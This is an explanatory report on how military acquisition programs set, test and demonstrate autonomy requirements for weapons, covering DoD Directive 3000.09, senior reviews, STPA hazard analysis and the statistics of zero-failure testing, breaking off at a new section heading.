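# Risks of achieving and demonstrating autonomous system attributes in military acquisition programs

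## What a program must show, and before which decisions

A military acquisition program is the organization, budget and schedule through which an armed force develops and buys a system. At set points, the program must ask a senior official or panel, the decision authority, for permission to begin full development, start production, or hand the system to units. It must support each request with evidence. For a radio or a truck, most of that evidence concerns performance. An autonomous system makes decisions and acts on them without continuous human control, so the evidence must also address whether it will stay within the limits its commander sets and whether people can still direct it and stop it in time. An attribute is a property that the system must have whatever its task.

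Most of the public rules on what a program must show come from the United States Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has rebranded the Department of War. The central one is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, so a program should confirm which edition applies to it. This section uses the 2023 wording.

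### Autonomous weapons, and why autonomy is not AI

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator watches it and can override it, as long as it needs no further input to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has picked. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. So a missile that an operator sends after one formation is semi-autonomous, while a missile that searches for any tank of a certain model is autonomous. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, calls this the most significant clarification in the new text. Even so, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s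 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

People often use "autonomy" and "artificial intelligence" interchangeably, which leads them to choose the wrong tests. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written mainly for government test teams, treats autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine and AI as a means of doing the task. The AI in an autonomous system may be a set of complex hand-written rules with no machine learning. Software that helps an analyst sort photographs may be very good AI, but it falls outside the guidebook's scope because it takes no physical action.

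Testers can measure an AI component without a particular mission in mind, for instance by how often it names an object correctly, but they have to judge an autonomous system in its mission, with its hardware and the people around it. An image recognizer's score of 98 out of 100 test pictures is useful, but a commander can infer almost nothing from it about whether the vehicle carrying the recognizer will stop at the edge of its operating area when it loses satellite navigation.

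### What the evidence has to support

The directive names three things in which testing, together with training, doctrine and tactics, has to give confidence.

The weapon must work as its users expect in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses feasible countermeasures. Trials against a fixed set of targets therefore test only part of this requirement.

The system also has to complete its engagements within a time, an area, and any other relevant constraints that match what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from the operator. For example, a munition authorized to search a five-kilometer square for thirty minutes must both stay inside the square and detect when it can no longer determine where the square is. That detection can fail even if the navigation has worked on every previous flight.

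Finally, the weapon has to be robust enough to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. The directive defines failure broadly, including not only coding errors and malfunctions but also operator mistakes, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations. A weapon that is fooled by an enemy decoy has therefore failed even if every part of it worked to specification. To "minimize" failures means to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels while the weapon still does its job. Unintended engagements are uses of force against people or things that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. As Scharre notes, the department does not expect zero failures.

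An overarching design rule applies to all three and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has not changed since 2012. It does not require a person to approve each shot, which would be hard to reconcile with the directive's process for approving weapons that choose their own targets. Officials sometimes describe the policy more strictly. In June 2026 a Pentagon official stated that a human is "always in the loop" for critical operational decisions, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The article is a Bloomberg report on revised targeting doctrine, which itself envisions AI initiating actions while people monitor. A program that based its requirement on the official's statement would build a different weapon from one that followed the directive.

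The directive is more concrete about the interface between operator and weapon. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

These requirements apply only to weapons, and the directive does not cover unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities or mines. The guidebook still recommends the directive's testing principles as best practice for every autonomous system. This seems right, because an unarmed cargo vehicle that leaves its lane can also kill people.

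### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The first edition of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) set a higher written standard than the 2023 edition. It stated that testing, training and doctrine "will ensure" that weapons behave as required, whereas the 2023 edition states that these measures "will provide sufficient confidence" that they do. Scharre calls the newer wording "a softer requirement".

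The "sufficient confidence" standard is less strict than the old one, but the old one could not be met if taken literally, because no finite number of trials guarantees what a weapon will do in every situation it may meet. Under the new standard, officials must judge whether there is enough evidence to act on, given what happens if they are wrong, and they can make and defend that judgment.

The directive gives programs and their reviewers little guidance on how much evidence is enough, and it contains no percentage. It ties the standard for testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or of interference by unauthorized parties, so a weapon that could kill a crowd needs stronger evidence than one that can only jam a radar. It also makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Where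 no such threshold exists for a kind of weapon, the program and its reviewers have to agree on a figure, and different panels could reasonably choose different ones.

The change of verb probably makes less practical difference than it appears to. In 2012 the Department of Defense already asked for test plans that met "a sufficient standard" in keeping with the consequences, which is the same sliding scale. The 2023 text also still uses "ensure" at the head of the section on testing. But the reviewers' own duty did change. They once had to "ensure" that a weapon met the conditions for approval, and now they have to "verify" it.

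Programs must now prove more claims, though to a lower standard. The 2012 edition limited engagements only in time, and the 2023 edition added limits on area and other operating conditions. Scharre reads the addition as ruling out any autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography. For a weapon that roams widely, the added claims may well matter more than the lower standard.

### The order of decisions

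The sequence starts with requirements, the statement of what the system must do and under what conditions. The guidebook summarizes the department's general instruction on testing as saying that developmental testers should join at this stage to check that the key technical requirements are measurable, testable and achievable. Testers have often played a minimal part at this stage in traditional programs. Their limited involvement does more harm with autonomy, because engineers have to build the means of testing into the system itself, which is hard to do later.

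The program must also work out whether it needs the senior review, a special approval that comes on top of the ordinary acquisition decisions. A standing working group will advise it. The Department of Defense exempts four uses:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed platforms or staffed installations against time-critical attacks, or against saturation attacks (those that come in overwhelming numbers), and that engage only materiel, meaning equipment and not people;
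- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by engaging only materiel;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as some forms of electronic attack.

The exemptions are wider than they were. In 2012 a supervised defensive weapon had to sit on the platform or installation with the people it protected, who, as Scharre points out, could then shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. That condition has gone. He also observes that the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles lacks the restriction to local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks. In one respect the rules are clearer: a weapon with any autonomous mode counts as autonomous, even if its crews mostly use it in a semi-autonomous one. None of the four exemptions releases a program from testing. The directive's rules on verification,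 validation and testing apply whatever the acquisition route. (Verification checks the system against its specification, validation against its intended use.)

A weapon that is not exempt must pass senior review before formal development, with approval from the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the largest programs, formal development begins at Milestone B, when the department commits to engineering the system. For others, it begins after the preliminary design review that ends the phase for maturing technology and reducing risk. At the senior review, the three officials can examine mostly designs and plans. They verify that the design allows for human judgment and keeps engagements within limits of time and area, that the design and concept of use together account for risks to non-targets,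 and that adequate test plans and a preliminary legal review exist.

Developmental testing comes next. Engineers and government testers look for faults and measure progress against the specification, usually testing parts first and then the whole system. In operational testing, typical users operate the system in realistic conditions to find out whether it is fit for use. For major programs, and others under its oversight, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the operational test plans and judges whether the testing was adequate. The two kinds of testing overlap more than this order suggests, and the guidebook calls for them to overlap further, as one continuous effort.

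The senior review before fielding has the same signatories, except that the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the one for Research and Engineering. The officials now look for results. They verify that the system, its interfaces and its training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment, and that testing has assessed performance under realistic conditions, including enemy action. They also verify that the program can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behavior, that someone will monitor it in service, and that the full legal review is complete.

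The review before development includes a specific item on the limits on time and area. The review before fielding does not, and covers those limits only through the general policy and the general item on testing. A panel could therefore complete the fielding list without asking directly whether anyone has shown that the weapon stops at its boundary. A careful program would present that evidence even if the panel didn't ask for it.

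"Fielding" means operational use under any acquisition route, so a program cannot avoid the review by calling its weapon a prototype. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding. If later changes to the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures take the weapon outside its approval, it needs both reviews again. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The sequence may also loosen. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes an October 2026 plan in which the department would use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which autonomous systems to expand and which to cut.

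### Lacking the attribute, or failing to show it

A program faces two risks at either review. Achievement risk is the risk that the system will not have the attribute when the decision is due, and demonstration risk is the risk that the program cannot show whether the system has it. Together they give four possible outcomes, assuming the authority follows the evidence.

| | The system has the attribute | The system lacks the attribute |
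|---|---|---|
| **The evidence appears to show the attribute** | The authority fields a sound system | The authority fields an unsafe system |
| **The evidence does not show the attribute** | The authority delays or rejects a sound system | The authority holds back an unsafe system |

The authority sees only whether the program has demonstrated the attribute (the row). It can't directly observe whether the system has the attribute (the column), and often the program can't either. The right response to a refusal depends on the column. If the system lacks the attribute, the engineers must redesign it. If the system has the attribute but the evidence is too thin, the program should buy better tests, because redesign would waste money and might break something that worked. A test that clearly exposes a fault shows that the system needs redesign.

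The authority can err by approving an unsound system or by holding back a sound one. Suppose 100 programs come up for review and 80 have sound systems. If the evidence satisfies the authority for 90% of the sound systems and 30% of the unsound ones, it approves 72 sound systems and 6 unsound ones, and holds back 8 sound systems and 14 unsound ones. If the authority then demands more from the same kind of tests, so that only 70% of the sound systems and 10% of the unsound ones pass, it approves 2 unsound systems instead of 6 but holds back 24 sound ones instead of 8. Changing the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, the program needs evidence that better distinguishes sound systems from unsound ones.

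An unsafe weapon in the field may attack civilians or friendly forces, or fall under an enemy's influence, and the fault may not appear until the weapon is in use. Delaying a sound weapon also does harm, because it leaves troops without a defense they could have had or keeps people in a dangerous job that a machine could do. The directive measures sufficiency against the consequences of unintended engagement and outside interference, but has no similar provision for the consequences of delay.

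The department has since added such a line for one class of system. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons and sensors on September 28, 2026. In it, he tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, and requires anyone who rejects a request to give a signed explanation. (*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he later issued a corrected version.) Weighing delay is reasonable, since slow approvals do harm people under drone attack. But because officials have to justify only their refusals, they will probably accept weaker evidence when they approve requests.

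## Turning an attribute into a requirement that can be tested

Officials at a senior review must verify that a weapon keeps its engagements within limits and that people can exercise judgment over its use. Neither phrase is specific enough to test. For example, a notional armed uncrewed aircraft flies at 50 meters per second. An operator authorizes it to spend up to 30 minutes searching an area of 10 by 10 kilometers for enemy radars and attacking those it finds. (All figures for this aircraft are illustrative.) To test whether the aircraft stays within its limits, the tester needs to know whether drifting 20 meters over the boundary counts as leaving the area, whether the area limit applies to the aircraft, its weapon or both, and whether it must hold while an enemy jams satellite navigation. Without those answers, two competent testers could watch the same flight and disagree about whether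 the aircraft passed.

"Under human control" is even harder to turn into a testable requirement, because an operator may have a stop button that always works but no way of knowing when to press it. US policy calls for "appropriate" human judgment, while some governments and campaign groups prefer "meaningful" human control. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study from CNA, the US Navy's federally funded research center, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) did not take a side, partly because "we cannot measure appropriateness or meaningfulness".

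Programs do not reliably turn policy into requirements. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office published a survey of 10 officials working on 10 Pentagon AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets of responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common the problem is, and some were at an early stage. The tenets are also broad, so some of these teams may not have known how to write them into a specification.

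### What goes wrong in requirements for autonomy

In theory, an outside company can design an acceptable system from a set of requirements alone, and a test organization can check the system against them. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems finds that this mostly works for hardware, power and communications but often fails for autonomous behavior, where requirements tend to be too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective or untestable. The underlying difficulty is that the people writing requirements cannot know the details of every situation the system will meet.

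The guidebook's example is a robot arm that must avoid objects in its workspace while it grasps a tool. Engineers with no background in autonomy tend either to specify so much that the designer has nothing left to decide, or to remove whatever looks untestable until only a high-level statement remains and the designer has to guess the rest. Those who specify too much also introduce contradictions. "The arm shall not contact objects" conflicts with "the arm shall grasp the tool", since a tool is an object. Forbidding contact only with the objects on a list creates a loophole, because no list can include everything that might enter the workspace.

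Both errors are easy to make with the aircraft. "Shall never leave the area" conflicts with "shall return to base" because the base is outside the area. A list of protected sites has the same gap as the list of objects if it is civilians' only protection.

Requirements can also fail by omitting what a human crew would infer. A pilot ordered to attack radars will not attack the weather radar at a civilian airport, but the requirements for an autonomous aircraft must state that exclusion. Components that each meet their own specifications can still interfere with each other, as when an underwater vehicle's acoustic communications disrupt its sonar. Narrowing the conditions under which a requirement applies makes it simpler but, according to the guidebook, may also make it inadequate. For example, a requirement that applied only in clear weather with perfect satellite navigation would be easy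 to test but of little use in a war.

Besides involving testers in drafting, the guidebook recommends that requirements describe what the system must do, but not how, unless the method itself matters. Drafters often copy human practice without noticing. For example, they might require the aircraft to fly parallel lanes because crewed aircraft do, when another pattern would cover the area faster. They should also state which decisions belong to the system, ask for the minimum capability needed, check that the requirements don't conflict, and record the operating constraints they have assumed. Finally, they should define where the autonomy software's job ends and where that of runtime assurance begins. Runtime assurance is a simple, trusted monitor that switches to a safe controller before the system breaks a limit.

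The guidebook also advises leaving room for changes and for failure modes that nobody has documented yet. This is hard to reconcile with a contract, where payment depends on fixed wording. One option is to fix the behavior and the threshold, and to agree in advance on how the parties can add to the list of conditions. The guidebook notes that its approach takes more effort at the start and needs scarce expertise, and that some qualitative goals are hard to quantify.

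### Building the requirement

A testable requirement for the aircraft's limits begins with observable behavior. "Stays within its limits" covers where the aircraft flies, what it attacks and when it stops, and any departure from these limits is a breach.

The requirement should state the operating conditions, meaning the environments, threats and system states in which the behavior must hold. An aircraft that stays within a boundary in still air may cross it in a strong crosswind. If the conditions are in a separate document that the contract does not cite, a contractor can pass the test on a calm day.

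The measure is the share of attempts that contain a breach, and it depends on what counts as an attempt. In 30 minutes the aircraft flies 90 kilometers and crosses the area about nine times, reaching an edge each time. If 1% of approaches to an edge ended in a breach, independently of one another, about 8.6% of searches would contain at least one. So the requirement has to define an attempt as a whole search. The position data must also come from tracking equipment on the test range, because the aircraft's log will show no breach if its own position estimate is wrong.

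Someone then has to choose a threshold, here 1% of searches, and justify it by the consequences. Straying 20 meters over empty desert in 1% of searches may be tolerable, but striking a village across the line that often is not, so a real program would probably set a separate, much stricter limit for strikes.

Requiring 95% confidence means the program must plan the test so that an aircraft whose true breach rate is above 1% would pass by luck at most 5% of the time. The chance that an aircraft that passes actually meets the 1% limit also depends on how likely it was to meet it before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%. With these two figures, the aircraft must complete about 300 searches, or 150 flying hours, without a breach.

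Because of that cost, the program should settle the test method when it sets the numbers. If it can afford only 30 hours of flying, it has to find other evidence or change the requirement, and it should learn this before it signs the contract.

Finally, the requirement needs to specify how the aircraft responds when the operating conditions no longer hold. Otherwise, its response will depend on chance or on the programmers' choices. Even if it responds within 2 seconds, the aircraft can fly another 100 meters first. The table gives the full requirement alongside one for operator intervention.

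| Part | Staying within limits | Operator intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | The aircraft shall stay inside the authorized area or its entry and exit corridor, attack only enemy radars inside the area, and stop searching and attacking after 30 minutes | The aircraft shall display each intended target at least 10 seconds before release. If a reason to stop appears, the operator shall be able to stop the attack |
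| Operating conditions | Day or night, wind up to 15 m/s, satellite navigation working, jammed or lost | The same, with a working link and a trained operator who supervises two aircraft |
| Measure | Share of complete searches with any breach, according to independent tracking | Share of attempts in which the weapons lock within 10 seconds of the reason appearing on the display |
| Threshold | At most 1% | At least 95% |
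| Confidence | 95% | 95% |
| Test method | Flights on an instrumented range, with simulation that flight data support | Typical operators, in simulators and in flight, who do not know when a reason to stop will appear |
| Response when conditions no longer hold | If its position error may exceed 50 meters, or another condition fails, the aircraft shall lock its weapons within 2 seconds, alert the operator and head home. The area limit then lapses, but the weapons stay locked | If the link fails for 5 seconds, the aircraft shall lock its weapons until an operator authorizes it again |

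In the operator requirement, time is measured from when the reason to stop appears, for example when a school bus parks beside the radar. Measuring from when the operator presses the button would test only the link and the aircraft. If these take 2 of the 10 seconds, the operator has 8 to notice the bus, understand what it means and act, so the test needs to measure attention and workload as well as time. The 5-second limit for a lost link is a compromise. With a shorter limit, brief interference would end many missions, while a longer one would let the aircraft fly more than 250 meters while armed and out of contact.

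### Finding the constraints that policy leaves out

A program that starts only from policy phrases will miss hazards that the phrases do not mention. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends finding these hazards with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a four-step method. STPA treats safety as a control problem, so it can find hazards even in a system whose parts all work.

Analysts begin by identifying the losses that the people involved want to avoid, the hazards that could lead to those losses, and the constraints that would prevent the hazards. For the aircraft, a loss would be an attack on a target the commander did not authorize. One hazard is an armed aircraft outside the area.

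Next, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming up. The operator sends the mission computer the boundary, the time limit and any order to stop. The mission computer steers the aircraft and arms the weapon, and it receives position data, sensor images and the state of the link.

The analysts then examine each command for ways it could be unsafe. STPA has four categories of unsafe command, illustrated here with the command to arm the weapon. The mission computer might fail to arm the weapon when an authorized radar is in range. It might arm the weapon when the aircraft is outside the area. It might arm the weapon too early, before the operator has finished checking the target. Or it might keep the weapon armed too long, past the thirtieth minute.

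Reversing an unsafe control action gives a constraint. For example, "the mission computer arms the weapon while the aircraft is outside the authorized area" becomes "the mission computer must not arm the weapon unless the aircraft is inside the authorized area".

In the last step, analysts work out how the unsafe action could happen. An enemy might transmit false satellite signals, causing the receiver to report an error of 5 meters when the true error is 2 kilometers. The limits requirement in the table does not cover this case, because its operating conditions include jammed and lost navigation but not false signals, and its response begins only when the aircraft's own estimate of its error grows. A further constraint would close much of this gap: the aircraft shall lock its weapons if its satellite position differs by more than 100 meters from the position it calculates from its motion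 sensors. In another scenario, the operator moves the boundary in mid-flight and the message never arrives. The aircraft should therefore have to confirm the new boundary before it can arm again. Testers can check both constraints directly.

The guidebook describes a case study by Bowers and Thomas (2023) of an uncrewed air vehicle controlled by a neural network. A team of experts applied STPA after the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but before the flight tests. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some handoffs between the human and the autonomy were ambiguous, and the maneuver meant to make the handover to a human safe may not have been safe. So the response to a problem needs analysis too. The case shows that the mandatory reviews had missed these issues, but not that STPA was the best way to find them, because it is a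 single case and no second team had the same time to try another method.

STPA results vary with the skill of the team, and the method does not directly produce a probability. Its advocates see the lack of a probability partly as a strength. Defense programs usually rank risks by probability and severity in a grid called a risk matrix. Gregorian and Yoo (2021), in *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, argue that people who use the matrix overlook hazards they cannot quantify and discover them only after an accident. They propose replacing probability with a rating of how effectively the program has mitigated the hazard. This rating can help a program decide which constraints to address first, but it can't supply the 1% in the limits requirement. STPA is useful mainly for defining the behavior, the operating conditions and the response.

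### Questions as contract terms

Stumborg and colleagues read almost 200 documents, including campaign literature against autonomous weapons, military targeting doctrine and papers on facial recognition, and extracted 4,641 concerns. Removing duplicates and out-of-scope concerns left 565 "risk elements" in 13 groups, such as command and control, human-machine teaming, and mission duration and geographic extent. Each element is a question, and a small change of wording turns it into a contract term. For example, "Can the system recognize symbols such as a Red Cross?" becomes "the system shall recognize symbols such as a Red Cross". According to CNA (2021), this can turn ethical principles into "measurable and testable contractual obligations".

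The study recommends tying such terms to a key performance parameter, an attribute so important that the department writes it into the program's baseline. Program managers would discard the elements that do not apply, then sort the rest into mandatory and desirable ones. The government can enforce the mandatory ones because it generally does not pay a contractor who fails to deliver them. Any risk that the program leaves untreated passes to the commanders who receive the system.

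Stumborg and colleagues describe most of the 565 elements as yes/no checks and only some as quantities. A yes/no check can be a good test. For example, an inspector can find out in minutes whether a policy exists for keeping training data. The elements on record-keeping are mostly of this kind, and Stumborg and colleagues propose that a system should count as "traceable" if it passes all 53 in one group. They admit that even there, a few depend on subjective words such as "suspect".

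Questions that begin with "can the system" make weak requirements because a single success is enough for a yes. A camera that once recognized a large, clean red cross from ten meters away can recognize the symbol. A usable requirement for the aircraft might be to recognize a 3-meter emblem from 1 kilometer in daylight on at least 95% of passes, and to report an emblem where there is none on at most 2%. The question gives only the behavior, so the program has to add the test conditions and the acceptable error rates. The elements on lost communications cover continuing the mission, circling, returning to base and self-destruction. An aircraft might be capable of all four, so the contract also has to specify which one it performs and when.

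Some elements are not measurable in any ordinary sense. One is whether a system can tell benign intentions from hostile ones, which the authors expect will require extensive basic research. Another is whether the operator is "sufficiently trained to appropriately judge" when to take over, which reuses the adjective that the study set aside as unmeasurable. The authors screened out concerns that were not "measurable, testable, or otherwise actionable", but "otherwise actionable" is a broad criterion. They also describe the elements as things to consider, which need not become requirements for every system, and the list serves that purpose well. Most of its performance questions would need more work before they could be used as contract language.

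### Passing the test without the attribute

One of the study's questions is whether the system has a geo-fence switch that disables its autonomous functions if it leaves its authorized area. A program can answer yes by installing the switch and showing it to an inspector. But the switch acts only after the aircraft has left the area, and if it relies on the aircraft's own position estimate, false satellite signals will defeat it. The program has then met a measurable substitute for the attribute without achieving the attribute itself.

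Stumborg and colleagues recommend a key performance parameter called the "presence of ethical use enablers". They chose it as a proxy for "ethical use" because the acquisition system can place requirements on machines but not on the people who use them. The reasoning is sound, but a program could install every enabler and still field a weapon that its crews misuse.

The aircraft's two requirements have the same weakness. An aircraft that turned back 3 kilometers from every edge would almost never breach its limits, but it would search only the middle 4 by 4 kilometers, or 16% of the area. The limits requirement therefore needs to be paired with a second requirement, such as that the aircraft search at least 90% of the area.

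An aircraft can also meet a threshold on average but fail it in some conditions. Suppose satellite navigation works in 90% of test searches and is jammed in the other 10%. If the aircraft breaches its limits in 0.1% of the first group and 8% of the second, its overall rate is 0.89% and it passes, even though a capable enemy would jam every mission. The threshold therefore has to apply to each set of conditions separately, which multiplies the number of trials needed.

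In the operator test, a person who stopped every attack would score 100% without judging any of them. Testers need to include attacks that the operator should allow, and to limit how many of those the operator may stop.

Flaws like these are cheap to fix while the requirement is still a draft. Before the contract is final, the program should have testers who did not write the requirement try to describe a system that would meet it and still be unsafe. If they find the flaw only after the contract is final, the contractor may already have delivered what the contract required, and the government will probably have to pay for the correction.

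## Why tests leave most situations unseen

The notional aircraft passes its limits requirement if it completes about 300 searches without a breach, but those searches can include only a tiny fraction of the situations it might meet in service. Suppose testers pick ten factors that could affect whether it stays inside its area: wind speed, wind direction, sun angle, visibility, terrain, ground cover, the quality of satellite navigation, the quality of the link, the number of radars and the shape of the area. Trying each factor at five levels gives 5 to the power of 10, or 9,765,625, combinations. Flying one 30-minute search for each would take a single aircraft about 557 years of continuous flight. 300 searches would cover at most 0.003% of the combinations.

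Ten factors is a low count, since the Department of Defense (DoD) lists ten for weather alone in its 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems. The guidebook adds terrain, background clutter, threats and friendly forces, for a total of "billions to trillions of combinations". When testing a crewed aircraft, testers can take for granted much of the pilot's ability to notice these conditions and adjust to them. They have to test that ability too when the system is autonomous.

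### Covering every pair

Combinatorial testing is based on the premise that most faults depend on only one or two conditions, in which case testers don't need to try every combination. Its simplest form, pairwise testing, makes every level of each factor appear at least once with every level of every other factor. Ten factors with five levels each form 45 pairs of factors, each with 25 pairs of levels, for a total of 1,125 pairs of levels. Each search sets all ten factors, so it covers 45 of these. Covering them all takes at least 25 searches, and planning software can usually find a plan that takes a few dozen.

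Forty well-chosen searches can guarantee that the aircraft has flown in its strongest wind with jammed navigation. If that combination always causes a breach, the testers will see it, but if it causes a breach one time in ten, a single search under those conditions has a 90% chance of missing the problem.

Pairwise testing is less likely to find faults that occur only when three conditions combine, such as low sun, snow on the ground and jammed navigation. Ten factors with five levels each produce 15,000 such triples, and 40 searches cover at most 4,800 of them, or 32%. Covering every triple takes at least 125 searches, and covering every set of four takes at least 625.

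The gaps between levels are probably a bigger problem. If the aircraft's turns widen steadily as the wind rises from 8 to 12 meters per second, an engineer can use the physics of flight to estimate the turn at 10. According to the DoD guidebook, a learned component may have no underlying physics model that consistently predicts its outputs. An image recognizer could identify a radar with the sun at 10 degrees and at 20 degrees but miss it at 14 because a reflection hides the edge of the dish. Testers can add levels, but they don't know in advance how close together the levels need to be.

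Sparrow, Tate and colleagues wrote *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018) for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers. They argue that designed experiments cannot guarantee adequate coverage of an advanced autonomous system. Its behavior also depends on what its memory contains and which courses of action it has worked out for itself, and a list of weather and terrain factors leaves those out. They exempt simple systems such as anti-lock brakes, which ordinary tests cover well because the brakes act by comparing one easily understood sensor reading with a threshold.

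DoD still recommends designed experiments for autonomous systems, and its regulations require scientific test design. I think designed experiments are useful even if they can't guarantee how a system will behave in untested situations, because testers learn more from 40 designed flights than from 40 haphazard ones.

### Counting trials without a failure

The figure of about 300 searches comes from a separate calculation. Let p be the highest breach rate that the requirement allows. An aircraft with exactly that rate completes one search without a breach with probability 1 − p, and completes n independent searches with probability (1 − p)^n. For confidence C, the test must be long enough that this lucky outcome has a probability of at most 1 − C:

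(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Take logarithms of both sides and divide by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality. The smallest sufficient number of trials, rounded up, is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 1% and C = 95%, this gives 298.07, so the aircraft needs 299 searches. With p = 0.1%, it needs 2,995. A limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many trials, or roughly 1,500 flying hours instead of 150. Simulation can supply more trials cheaply, but they are useful only to the extent that the simulation resembles flight.

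The method is impractical for very rare failures. Sparrow and colleagues cite systems that contain explosives, which usually have to show a chance of catastrophic failure below one in a million. Under the formula, that would take about three million trials. Programs rely on analysis instead, which they can do because engineers understand fairly well what sets off an explosive, but nobody has a comparable theory of when a learned recognizer will mistake a school for a radar station.

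The test also rejects many systems that meet the requirement. Suppose the aircraft breaches its limits in 0.5% of searches, half the rate the requirement allows. Its chance of completing 299 searches without a breach is 0.995^299, or about 22%, so it fails the test about 78% of the time. This is called demonstration risk, because the program probably can't show an attribute that the aircraft has.

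| True breach rate | Chance of failing the 299-search test |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 26% |
| 0.035% | 10% |

To have a 90% chance of passing, the aircraft has to be about 28 times better than the requirement. The program can reduce the risk of failing an aircraft that meets the requirement by flying more searches and allowing some breaches. Allowing one breach in 473 searches gives the same 95% confidence and raises the 0.5% aircraft's chance of passing from 22% to about 32%. Raising that chance to 90%, while still failing 95% of aircraft at the 1% limit, takes about 2,550 searches with up to 17 breaches allowed, which is more than eight times as many searches as the test that allows none.

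A program may be tempted to save money by repeating the short test until the aircraft passes. If it makes small changes after each failure and none of them helps, an aircraft at the 1% limit has about a 22% chance of passing at least one of five attempts. A decision authority that sees only the successful attempt will think the evidence is much stronger than it is, so it should ask how many attempts came before.

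### The unknown distribution of use

The formula works only if the searches are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as real use, and both requirements are hard to meet.

Searches are not independent if a shared cause makes them succeed or fail together. Suppose the program flies all 299 searches in ten days, and each day's weather determines whether the aircraft stays inside its area. The program then has only ten independent trials. Ten trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 26%.

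A failure rate is an average over conditions, so it changes with the mix of conditions. Suppose the aircraft breaches its limits in 0.2% of searches over open desert and 4% over towns. If 5% of the test searches are over towns, its overall rate is 0.39%. If it then goes to a war where 60% of searches are over towns, the rate rises to 2.48% with no change to the aircraft. Testers could catch this difference by setting separate thresholds for desert and town, but they would still miss any difference that nobody thought to specify.

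Sparrow and colleagues argue that sampling cannot solve the coverage problem for autonomous systems, because the true mix of machine status, environment, mission and training data that a system will meet is "likely to be unknown", even without an enemy. The GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb described in DoD's guidebook, is a good illustration. It was a weapon for static targets such as buildings until crews worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. Testers who had sampled perfectly from the planned use could have told those crews little about the new one. An autonomous weapon would have to handle such a change without a crew to judge whether the new use was working.

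The argument is weaker for a system with a narrow job. The designers of a gun that defends a ship against missiles can probably list most of the ways a missile will approach, whereas the search aircraft will have to operate wherever the next war is fought. Its program can still report a breach rate below 1% with 95% confidence, as long as it describes the mix of conditions tested and limits the claim to that mix. A commander can then compare those conditions with the ones expected where the aircraft is going.

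### Components that nobody can read

Engineers can reason about untested conditions if they can read a design and work out what it would do. They often can't do this with machine learning, because a component's rules are derived from examples during training instead of being written by engineers. The DoD guidebook gives the example of a camera-equipped vehicle that may have learned to stop for a certain shade of red instead of for stop signs. It would pass every trial that contained an ordinary stop sign, but it would also stop for a red barn. Large hand-written programs can be almost as difficult to analyze.

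Rare objects make this worse. Sparrow and colleagues explain that developers with few examples of a rare object tend to reuse them in training and testing, so all the test sets look alike. A recognizer can then score well because it has learned the peculiarities of a few pictures. DoD Manual 5000.101 (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, addresses part of this problem by calling for an independent test set that the developers never see and that includes unfamiliar examples. Such a set will expose a recognizer that has memorized its pictures, but the people who compile it can include only what they have thought of.

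The manual also warns that developers who train twice on the same data may get two different models. A program that retrains its recognizer after 200 successful searches therefore can't simply count those searches as tests of the new model. Some systems may also keep learning in service, so test results describe them only as they were when tested. In DoD's example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and teaches itself to avoid brown surfaces, which might later keep it off a good dirt road.

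Copies of the same software also tend to fail in the same way. Sparrow and colleagues raise the possibility of failures across a whole force, perhaps all at once. An average failure rate of 1% could mean one lost mission in every hundred, spread out over time, or months without a failure followed by one foggy morning when nearly every aircraft fails.

### Behavior that appears only in the whole system

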